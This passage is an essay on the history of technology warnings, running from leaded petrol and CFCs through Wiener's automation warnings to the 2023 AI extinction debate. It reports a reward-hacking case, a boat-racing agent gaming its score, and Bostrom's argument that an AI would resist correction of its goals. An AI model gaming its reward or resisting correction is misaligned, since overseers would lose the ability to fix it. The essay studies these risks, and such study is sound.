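Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Aircraft were still collecting the measurements over Antarctica that confirmed chlorine as the cause of the ozone loss there. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and the treaty came into force in 1989. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the treaty as a model for harms that fall on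 people outside a trade. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

### Why one delay was so much longer

American officials took 51 years from Clark's letter to issue binding limits on lead in petrol. They took four years from the ozone prediction to ban CFCs in most spray cans, and governments took thirteen years to agree a treaty. The ozone warning succeeded sooner, even though it began with no victims and the lead warning began with dead workers.

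The most important difference was probably who did the research. NASA, universities and the British Antarctic Survey studied ozone with public money, so no company controlled what they measured or published. The law had also changed. Cumming had no power over leaded petrol in 1925, but after 1977 the Clean Air Act let officials restrict a substance before any damage occurred, if they could reasonably expect it to harm the ozone layer.

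DuPont and its rivals could also expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas the Ethyl Corporation existed to sell lead additives. The ozone hole gave the public a single alarming event, much as a steamboat explosion had, but lead lowered the IQ of millions of children by a few points each, which no parent could see.

### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* covers both histories. The first volume, published in 2001, included asbestos and CFCs among its fourteen cases, and the second added leaded petrol and others in 2013. These cases can show how people come to ignore sound warnings, but they cannot show that a demand for proof is a bad sign, because companies also demand proof when a warning is false.

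In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner checked 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms against reviews by international bodies, national agencies or, failing those, scientific journals. Only four passed their strict test for a false positive, which excludes any alarm that no regulator acted on. The list of cases that Hansen and Tickner published in 2013 divides as follows.

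| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution carried a risk of its own | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, swine flu, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to be as bad as the year before, but the blight was not as bad.

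This sample also depends on an earlier choice, because critics had picked the cases as their best examples of needless alarm. That should have raised the share of false alarms, yet at least some of the risks, such as lung cancer from second-hand smoke, were plainly real. But the figure of four false alarms depends heavily on the counting rules. It leaves out eleven unregulated alarms, including the scare over the measles vaccine, which was false by any ordinary standard. If all eleven and all 32 uncertain cases were false, the total would be 47, more than half the list. Hansen and Tickner are therefore too confident when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between".

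Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also attacked the "real" category, arguing that the reviewers had treated cautious official assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical links as proven causes, so that even a risk that did not exist could be classed as real. The list gives him some support, since it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk although American food regulators consider it generally safe. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of precautionary regulation, complained in a piece published by the Cambridge Network that genetically modified crops were still listed as uncertain. A fair count would start from all the warnings of a given period, before anyone knew how they turned out, and neither review did that.

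### When a demand for proof is a delay

Some politicians, investors and researchers now want firm evidence of harm before governments impose costly rules on AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that tobacco and fossil fuel companies made the same request for years. They quote S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, who later called such a request "always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that AI companies control much of the evidence, and that some harms are hard to measure or have never happened before.

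The comparison shows that people have used the demand for stronger evidence to stall, but similar wording does not make the AI warnings true. Casper and colleagues' more useful point is a distinction between rules about what companies may do and rules about how they work and what they must report. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to hurry with requirements to register powerful systems, assess their risks and report accidents, because these produce the missing evidence. The history of leaded petrol supports their view. The 1926 committee did not need to ban it to prevent forty years of ignorance. A rule requiring independent measurement of lead in city air and people's blood would have cost little, and it might have led to better measurement methods much sooner.

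People who want more evidence before acting argue that acting too soon also does harm, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme supports their argument. President Ford's expert advisers backed the programme unanimously, many of them thinking there was little to lose. About 40 million people received the vaccine. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the rate was several times higher among the vaccinated. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. A British team had already injected six volunteers with the virus, found only minor symptoms in four, and advised against mass vaccination.

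One member of the advisory committee had suggested a middle course, like the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want for AI: make the vaccine, but store it until the epidemic showed signs of coming. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others discussed the idea during a break and rejected it, because people could fall ill and die before the doses reached them. They were wrong about the threat from swine flu, but their objection was sound. Gathering evidence first works best against a harm like lead, which leaves decades to act on the measurements.

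## 1947 to 1976: warnings about automation and thinking machines

After the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned that machines might do harm before anyone understood what they were doing, and that this harm could come much faster than lead poisoning. He also warned that such machines would put millions of people out of work. Trade unionists and managers heard mostly about the job losses, while scientists heard mostly about the loss of control.

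Wiener had spent part of the war working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. Aeroplanes had become too fast for gunners to work out where to fire, so a machine had to predict their paths. His book *Cybernetics* (1948) developed a general science of control from such problems. Its central idea was feedback, in which a machine measures the result of its own action and corrects the next one, as a steering engine does with a ship's rudder.

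In January 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* printed Wiener's refusal to share his work with an engineer at Boeing, and his vow to publish nothing that could do harm in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Triclot (2006) points out in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* that many scientists were campaigning against the arms race. But Wiener, who held himself responsible for his invention, was mostly alone in his stand on automation.

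### A letter to the car workers

On 13 August 1949 Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union. A large corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic controls. The letter, which is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), sets out the technical advice he could have given, which was to build a small, cheap, fast computer, feed it readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, and let it drive shafts and motors while other instruments checked the result. One design would suit many industries, because engineers would only have to change the "taping", or program. Wiener wrote that the system would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees".

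Wiener guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war drew workers into the forces and employers had to replace them. He had turned the company down, but he thought that was useless by itself because someone else would soon have the same idea. He suggested that Reuther's union either "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to make the machines and keeping the profits for labour, or try to suppress the idea. He would support either policy and wanted no payment.

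The two men corresponded for several years. Triclot reports that they considered a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but it came to nothing. The union bargained over the consequences of automation instead. In 1955 it won payments from Ford to top up laid-off workers' state benefits, but the companies still decided which machines to install.

### The "longhair" and the businessmen

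Wiener (1950) took the forecast to the general public in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slaves must accept a slave's conditions. He predicted that the result would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He expected machines to take over low-level judgement in offices as well as factories, but not to affect the corner grocery or, for the most part, the farm labourer.

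Newspapers made these warnings sound wilder. A *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* report of August 1950, reprinted by the blog Afflictor, begins, "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will".

Time magazine described a change in his reputation at around the same time. Three years earlier he had been a "longhair" with an odd new word, and people had "pooh-poohed" him as an alarmist. Now "shorthaired, hardheaded businessmen" were listening, and nobody laughed when he repeated his warning at a management society's dinner in Manhattan.

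Another speaker at the dinner was an executive of Remington Rand, which had a machine to sell. He described UNIVAC, a computer that could work out the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, but did not say how many clerks it would replace. He was sure it was no Frankenstein's monster. He argued that every new tool had done good in the end and that people had always accepted new tools gradually. Wiener's alarm did not hurt the company at this dinner, since it confirmed that the machine worked.

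Luther Gulick, who ran the Institute of Public Administration, estimated that machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories employing more than a hundred, and would displace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. But American factories employed about one and a half million more people in 1960 than in 1950. He had estimated what machines could do, then assumed that employers would buy them at once and that output would not grow.

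Wiener's fellow scientists were less impressed than the managers. Steve Heims, a historian who introduced a later edition of Wiener's book, writes that his refusal to do military work offended or embarrassed most of them, and that outside mathematics they thought him "an eccentric at best". The managers had no reason to mind this refusal. Wiener warmed to them in return, writing in 1954 that two large meetings with managers had left him less pessimistic.

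### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener had tried to publish his warning about control in 1949, when *The New York Times* asked him for an article on the machine age. He wrote that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". According to Pessimists Archive, a newsletter on old fears of new technology, the editor rejected two drafts and then wanted to combine them, and Wiener gave up.

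Wiener made the case in full in a lecture in December 1959, which the journal *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed the common belief that a machine can only give back what people have put into it and so must stay under their control. His counterexample was a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had written it, using tactics he had not foreseen.

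Wiener also warned that people might be able to understand anything a machine does, given time, but that the machine may finish long before they understand it, just as a driver can hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it. An off switch is not enough, because somebody has to know in time that the machine needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

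Wiener also warned that a machine could do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. His more alarming example was a machine that decided when to launch missiles. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should first check that its goal is what they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

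None of this requires a machine to be malicious or even very clever. Wiener added that cleverness would make matters worse, because people want a servant to be both intelligent and obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Researchers who later warned of human extinction from AI used both arguments. But Wiener asked only that understanding keep pace with performance. He proposed no law or halt to research, so officials had nothing definite to do.

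### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces his main argument. He argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. To think otherwise, Samuel wrote, was to believe in magic or to hold that the human will is an illusion.

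Samuel worked for a company that sold computers, but he also knew more about learning programs than almost anyone alive. His own research is the best place to test his reply. His program scored each position on the board by adding up features, such as an advantage in pieces, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The program then looked several moves ahead. If the score there differed from the first score, it adjusted the weights to narrow the gap. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the list of features and the method of adjustment, but not the weights. In the abstract of his paper, he described their correct values as "unknown and unspecified", and reported that the program could learn to outplay him in 8 or 10 hours of machine play.

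So what came out had been put in only in a loose sense. The method and the rules determined the weights, but Samuel could not have written them down. The connection is far looser in present systems. Engineers choose a network's design, its training data and a measure of success, and training then sets billions of weights (175 billion in GPT-3, a language model of 2020). Nobody chooses the features or can tell from the weights everything the system will do, so developers have to test it.

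A goal that people give a machine can also go wrong in the way Wiener described. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant good racing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet it outscored human players by about 20 per cent. Samuel could fairly have said that the program had no will and was following its programmers' instructions. Wiener could have agreed, since his concern was that a machine would follow its instructions even when they failed to capture what people wanted.

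Samuel did allow an exception. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that he thought a machine built like a brain, which learned by strengthening its own connections, might act independently of people. Samuel considered building one about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck supported Samuel with an estimate that copying the brain's cells at 5 cents each and its connections at 1 cent each would cost more than $1 quintillion. At those prices, ten billion cells with a hundred connections each would cost about $10.5 billion. With ten thousand connections each, they would cost about $1 trillion, a millionth of the printed sum. Samuel also expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding, because he thought they could improve it only by understanding it better. Neural networks have since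 improved largely because engineers made them bigger and gave them more data, while understanding of them has lagged behind.

Pessimists Archive concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. It is right that no learning machine has started a nuclear war, but Wiener gave no date for that catastrophe. Engineers now know the fault he described, in which a machine pursues the goal it was given instead of the one its makers meant. His account fits the machines built after 1960 better than Samuel's does, though Samuel's was more accurate about the machines of that year.

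### The Triple Revolution

Wiener gave dates in his warning about job losses, and the first had passed by the early 1960s. In his last book, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". He died on 18 March 1964. Four days later, a group of American intellectuals made much the same point in a memorandum they sent to President Johnson.

Thirty-four people signed the statement by the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), among them the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The three revolutions were "cybernation" (computers controlling automatic machinery), nuclear weapons and the demand for civil rights. The signers argued that the three were connected, because Black Americans were demanding jobs just as jobs were disappearing, and arms spending employed 6 to 8 million people directly, so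 disarmament would expose how little work was left.

The signers estimated that 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official figure, which left out the many who had stopped looking. They calculated that private industry, by its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962. They still wanted the government to encourage cybernation, and to give every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked.

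Modern Age, a conservative journal, counted more than five hundred newspapers and magazines that had discussed the document within about a year. Much of the coverage was mocking. Life (1964) called the signers "far-out thinkers", and Burck called the committee "offbeat". The White House replied politely and promised "thoughtful consideration".

The president had already acted on a milder version of the worry. In *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, Johnson (1964) asked Congress on 9 March for a national commission on automation. The committee sent its memorandum two weeks later, so it could not have prompted his request.

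### One sum, two conclusions

The sociologist Daniel Bell wrote the most careful reply, in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He thought unemployment was serious but automation was not the cause. If 70 million workers produced 3 per cent more an hour each year, he reasoned, the economy would need about 2 million extra jobs a year to offset the gain in efficiency. Another 1.5 million young people a year were about to start looking for work. Commentary's *Automation and the State*, which argued the other side, started from almost identical figures.

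Bell and The Triple Revolution disagreed about whether spending could grow fast enough. Bell reported an estimate that output had to rise 4.5 per cent a year to keep unemployment steady, and it had done so in only three of the previous eight years. He blamed weak government policy in the 1950s. The Triple Revolution argued that finding enough extra demand would get harder every year. Bell's view was a new form of compensation theory, the old claim that displaced workers find other jobs. McCulloch had expected customers to spend their savings without any help, while Bell expected the government to ensure there was enough spending.

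Bell also denied that automation was unusually fast. Harrington, one of the signers, had noted in *Statues of Daedalus* (1965) that ten men could now make as many engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954. Bell's essay opens with a saying that applies to such cases, "For example is no proof." The largest rise in output per hour since the war had come in farming, as surplus workers left the land. In a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees, computers had displaced only 1,628 in three years, and no more than 2 per cent of those, about 33 people, had lost their jobs.

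### The commission of 1966

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its members included Bell; Robert Solow, the economist whose work Bell relied on; Thomas Watson of IBM; and Walter Reuther, whom Wiener had written to fifteen years before. In its February 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the commission wrote that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It concluded that technology helped determine which people lost their jobs, while the general level of demand determined how many were unemployed and for how long.

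The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but recommended a modest form of its remedy. It proposed public jobs for people who could not find work and a minimum income for poor families. Congress never enacted a national minimum income, though a bill for one passed the House twice in the early 1970s before failing in the Senate. Reuther and the other trade unionists on the commission accepted its report but complained that it lacked urgency.

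The government's annual averages for unemployment bear the commission out:

| Year | | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | Wiener writes to Reuther | 5.9% |
| 1953 | Last year of the Korean War | 2.9% |
| 1958 | Worst year of the decade | 6.8% |
| 1964 | The Triple Revolution | 5.2% |
| 1966 | The commission reports | 3.8% |
| 1969 | Wiener's twenty years end | 3.5% |

The Korean War began ten months after Wiener's letter and partly tested his two-year forecast. The armed forces took in large numbers of men, and unemployment fell by half. Wiener might have objected that he meant a war as large as the Second World War.

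The Triple Revolution failed a clearer test. Output grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1964 to 1966, after a large tax cut, and the country added some 8.6 million jobs by 1969. The signers had not expected black unemployment to drop substantially, but the rate for non-white workers fell from 9.6 per cent in 1964 to 6.4 per cent in 1969. It was still twice the white rate. The Vietnam War helped by putting roughly 800,000 more people in uniform and raising military spending. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the overall 1969 rate to only about 4.4 per cent, but nobody can say how many civilian jobs depended on the war.

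*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an essay on a web forum, calls Wiener's predictions naive for ignoring how economies adjust. One commenter objects that Wiener never gave a time scale and simply expected AI too soon. Wiener did give dates in his letter to Reuther, but they were wrong. Bailey, in *Were the Luddites Right?*, counters Wiener by citing the growth in American employment from 59 million in 1950 to 146 million in 2007. Much of that was population growth, but the share of adults in work also rose, from about 56 to 63 per cent, mainly because more women took jobs. Wiener's biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman argue in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* that the trend has since moved in the direction he predicted. Even if it has, his forecast of disaster by 1969 was a poor guide for anyone planning in 1949.

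### The trades that went

The warning was more accurate for particular trades. Competition from oil and gas, which Bell blamed for the loss of hundreds of thousands of coal jobs, explains only part of the loss, and machines account for most of the rest. Between 1950 and 1960 American output of soft coal fell by a fifth, while the number of miners fell from about 416,000 to 169,000. If output per miner had stayed the same, about 83,000 miners would have lost their jobs instead of nearly 250,000.

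Bell did accept that computers threatened to eliminate the newspaper typesetters' trade. He recommended letting it shrink through retirement, as Victorian bootmaking had. The New York printers had refused this and wanted the number of jobs fixed permanently. In 1974 they agreed to let the publishers automate in return for guaranteed jobs until retirement, and *The New York Times* set its last page of metal type in 1978. The trade disappeared, but the printers kept their pay, unlike the handloom weavers.

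Economists remembered only the national result. Lawrence Summers, later the US Treasury secretary, recalled that in the 1970s the debate seemed to be between "smart people" such as Solow and "stupid people", whom he identified as "a bunch of sociologists". Bell, however, was a sociologist who had sided with Solow. Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* reports that Summers came to wonder whether the "stupid people" had been right.

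### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words and turned the user's sentences into questions without understanding them. If a user mentioned their mother, it might ask to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program, yet she soon asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

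This alarmed Weizenbaum, who argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do even if they can. He thought they should not take over work that depends on respect, understanding and love, such as that of a judge or a therapist. He called some proposed research "obscene". While Samuel had asked whether machines could ever escape their instructions, Weizenbaum thought that even good performance would not settle whether computers should do such work.

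John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". His main objection was that nobody could tell what "obscene" ruled out, so officials or activists could use the word to stop any research they disliked. The objection was fair, because Weizenbaum gave no test for judging projects, and a ban on research into whole subjects would have needed one. But this vagueness does not weaken Weizenbaum's narrower claim about judges, which a legislature could easily write into law.

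Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, so McCarthy could not suggest that he did not understand computers, and instead attacked his reasoning and tone. Two of McCarthy's Stanford colleagues also published critical reviews. Weizenbaum kept his professorship, but AI researchers came to see him as an opponent instead of a colleague, while critics of technology in America and Germany welcomed him. Other scientists accepted his technical results but stopped taking his advice, as they had with Wiener when he refused military work.

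Weizenbaum's predictions were partly right. He thought machines that understood speech would solve no pressing human problem and would mainly make it easier to listen in on people. Governments have used them to eavesdrop, but the machines also let people who cannot type write letters. He was right that people would confide in a program that did not understand them, as his secretary had. He and the psychiatrists disagreed about whether this harms people, and ELIZA's popularity could not settle the question.

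## 2000 to 2024: warnings of human extinction from AI

In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that had celebrated digital technology for most of a decade, published a long essay about how new inventions could wipe out humanity. Its author, Bill Joy, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Wiener had feared a machine that pursued the wrong goal, but in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) was more afraid of machines that could copy themselves.

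Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Atomic weapons had needed rare materials and large factories, whereas a small group might misuse these technologies with knowledge alone. He expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would make an intelligent robot possible, and he thought robots might then replace people.

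A passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil had persuaded Joy that people could drift into depending on machines until they no longer dared to switch them off. On the next page, he learned that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski "clearly a Luddite" but thought that this did not refute the argument. He also took care to tell readers that he was not a Luddite himself.

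Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", a decision to stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. He pointed to the United States, which had unilaterally given up biological weapons before the 1972 treaty against them. The precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) shared Joy's fear of self-replication but rejected his remedy.

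John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they accused him of "tunnel vision" for looking at technology and leaving out society. In the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators and worried neighbours had slowed the industry to a crawl. Consumers were already boycotting genetically modified food. Brown and Duguid thought people like Joy helped to prevent the futures they predicted, and were grateful to him for raising the alarm. They also thought robots could not learn in any significant way, and computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old.

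Their judgement of machines lasted about twenty years. The argument about society is better, but it works only if people take the alarm seriously. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn the public against nuclear power, but people cannot learn that way from an accident that kills everyone.

### The bug, the goo and the collider

Joy's essay came out three months after the year 2000 bug passed without disaster. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Brown and Duguid took this as proof that planned action can prevent harm, but many other people decided that the experts had invented the problem.

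The millennium bug was real. It made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. But Italy and South Korea spent far less on repairs than the United States and also had little trouble, partly because they used software that American suppliers had already repaired. The repairs probably prevented a great many errors in billing, payroll and medical records, and the predictions of falling aircraft and failed power grids were probably a false alarm.

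"Grey goo" was the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's name for tiny machines that would copy themselves out of whatever lay around them. He warned in 1986 that they could outcompete real bacteria and reduce all life to dust within days. Joy thought the breakthrough that would make such machines possible was quite likely within twenty years. No government stopped anyone from trying, but the breakthrough had not come by 2020, so his warning was a false alarm, at least on timing. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society reported that it had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that the machines were possible, and Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

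In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together, sued to stop it because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the earth and the stars with even more energy for billions of years without destroying them. The collider started that September and no black hole appeared. This was another false alarm, and the physicists could explain why beforehand. AI researchers can't offer the same reassurance, because they have no comparable evidence from nature.

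### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous unless its makers learned how to give it the right goals, and he spent the following years writing about how to do that. In an essay published in 2008, he explained that an AI could kill people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Most of his readers found him through blogs. He had no degree or university post, which made it easy for academics to ignore him.

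*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, became a bestseller and was harder to ignore than earlier warnings. It rests partly on the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, whose abilities would soon leave people far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

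Bostrom also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop anyone changing the goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains how this adds to Wiener's problem. People who have given a machine the wrong goal will want to correct it, and a machine that protects its goals will resist. If it has also made itself much cleverer than they are, it will probably succeed. The argument depends heavily on how quickly machines improve and on whether they pursue goals so single-mindedly, and nobody could settle either question in 2014.

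### Mars, Ned Ludd and science fiction

The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk took up the warning that year, and Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told an interviewer in February 2015 that working on the problem would be like "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he argued that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever, and that machines with human abilities would need very different methods. Translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime, but they still translated worse than people did.

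Ng had a sound reason for waiting, since research on the safety of a machine that nobody knows how to design may well be wasted. But if the preparations take twenty years, waiting makes sense for a danger two centuries away and not for one twenty years away. Ng also argued that researchers were not on the way to a conscious machine, but Wiener's and Bostrom's arguments don't depend on machines being conscious.

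He thought job losses were the greater danger. In March 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested that governments might pay people to study (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he complained that talk of evil AI was helping to whitewash job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business 2017). So he dismissed a warning about safety partly to make one about jobs, and his warning about jobs was premature. American unemployment fell from 4.9 per cent in 2016 to 3.7 per cent in 2019.

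The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, ran the annual "Luddite Award" for which Hawking was nominated. On 19 January 2016 ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists" about AI had won with 27 per cent of a public vote, ahead of candidates such as the states that had banned red light cameras. Its president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was a Luddite, but argued that frightening talk would lead politicians and the public to stop supporting useful research. Opponents of genetically modified crops had shown that this could happen. It has not happened with AI so far. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year of the loudest warnings.

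Atkinson also objected to "sci-fi doomsday scenarios". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a scholarly version of the same complaint, treating the fear that an armed, autonomous AI could destroy humanity as an overestimate and expectations of AI as "fundamentally shaped by fiction". People who have seen killer robots in many films can picture them easily, and may therefore think them likely. That is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about how the end will come, but it has no bearing on arguments that don't involve robots, such as Wiener's bottle factory. Joy thought fiction had the opposite effect on him, since he had grown up with *Star Trek* and wondered why its murderous machines had never worried him. Some of the evidence also comes from laboratories. In 2022 researchers reported that a program for designing medicines could just as easily propose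 thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known.

### The letter and the sentence

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions in ordinary language, in November 2022. On 22 March 2023, eight days after the company released a stronger model called GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed, as did the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and tens of thousands of others followed. The signers asked both whether people should risk losing control of civilisation and whether they should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones".

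No laboratory paused, and Musk had incorporated his own AI company that same month. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, and he wrote an article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI. The statement did not mention jobs or propose any action, so laboratory heads could sign it without promising anything.

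Some sceptics had argued that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that the simple way to deal with a doomsday computer was "don't build one." Swoboda and colleagues point out that the pause letter was an attempt to use one of those chances. The laboratories ignored it, which suggests that declining to build something is much harder when several rivals are building it.

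### Distraction and criti-hype

In June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru told a human rights conference that the talk of extinction was a diversion, and that some of those warning of it had invested heavily in AI companies. An editorial in *Nature* that month argued that stories of doom encouraged countries to race each other and let a small group of executives dominate the discussion of rules, while biased and intrusive systems were already hurting people.

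Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, found little evidence for this. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the concern, which is a simpler explanation than the concern causing the investment. They accept that some trade-offs are real, because removing prejudice from a system's training data might do nothing to keep the system under control. Their evidence shows that officials continued to address present harms, but it cannot show how much more officials would have done without the talk of extinction. Researchers have since tested part of the claim by experiment.

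Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that takes a seller's claims at face value and then worries about them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues that such criticism "both needs and feeds the hype". One of the paper's examples is a senator who feared in 2021 that software for reading emotions would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd. The software could not do this, because people do not show their feelings uniformly enough. Banning its use at protests would also have left employers free to use it on job applicants.

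In the summer of 2023 Vinsel made a similar complaint about the pause letter in *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review). He thought the letter's backers and the industry's boosters were spreading the same "feverish visions of the future", and that early stories about a new technology are almost always wrong. Sellers can profit from fear, because a company head who says his product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is. Wiener's alarm had likewise done no harm to the makers of UNIVAC. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate to license powerful models, and critics suspected he wanted rules that small competitors could not meet.

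The laboratory heads were worried about AI before they had much to sell, which weakens the charge that their warnings were marketing. Demis Hassabis made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The charge also assumes that the technology can't do what is claimed. That is true of emotion-reading software, but anyone with an internet connection could see what ChatGPT did. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) collects accusations that the people warning about AI are salesmen and also that they are neo-Luddites, and it is hard to see how one person could be both.

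### What changed in 2023

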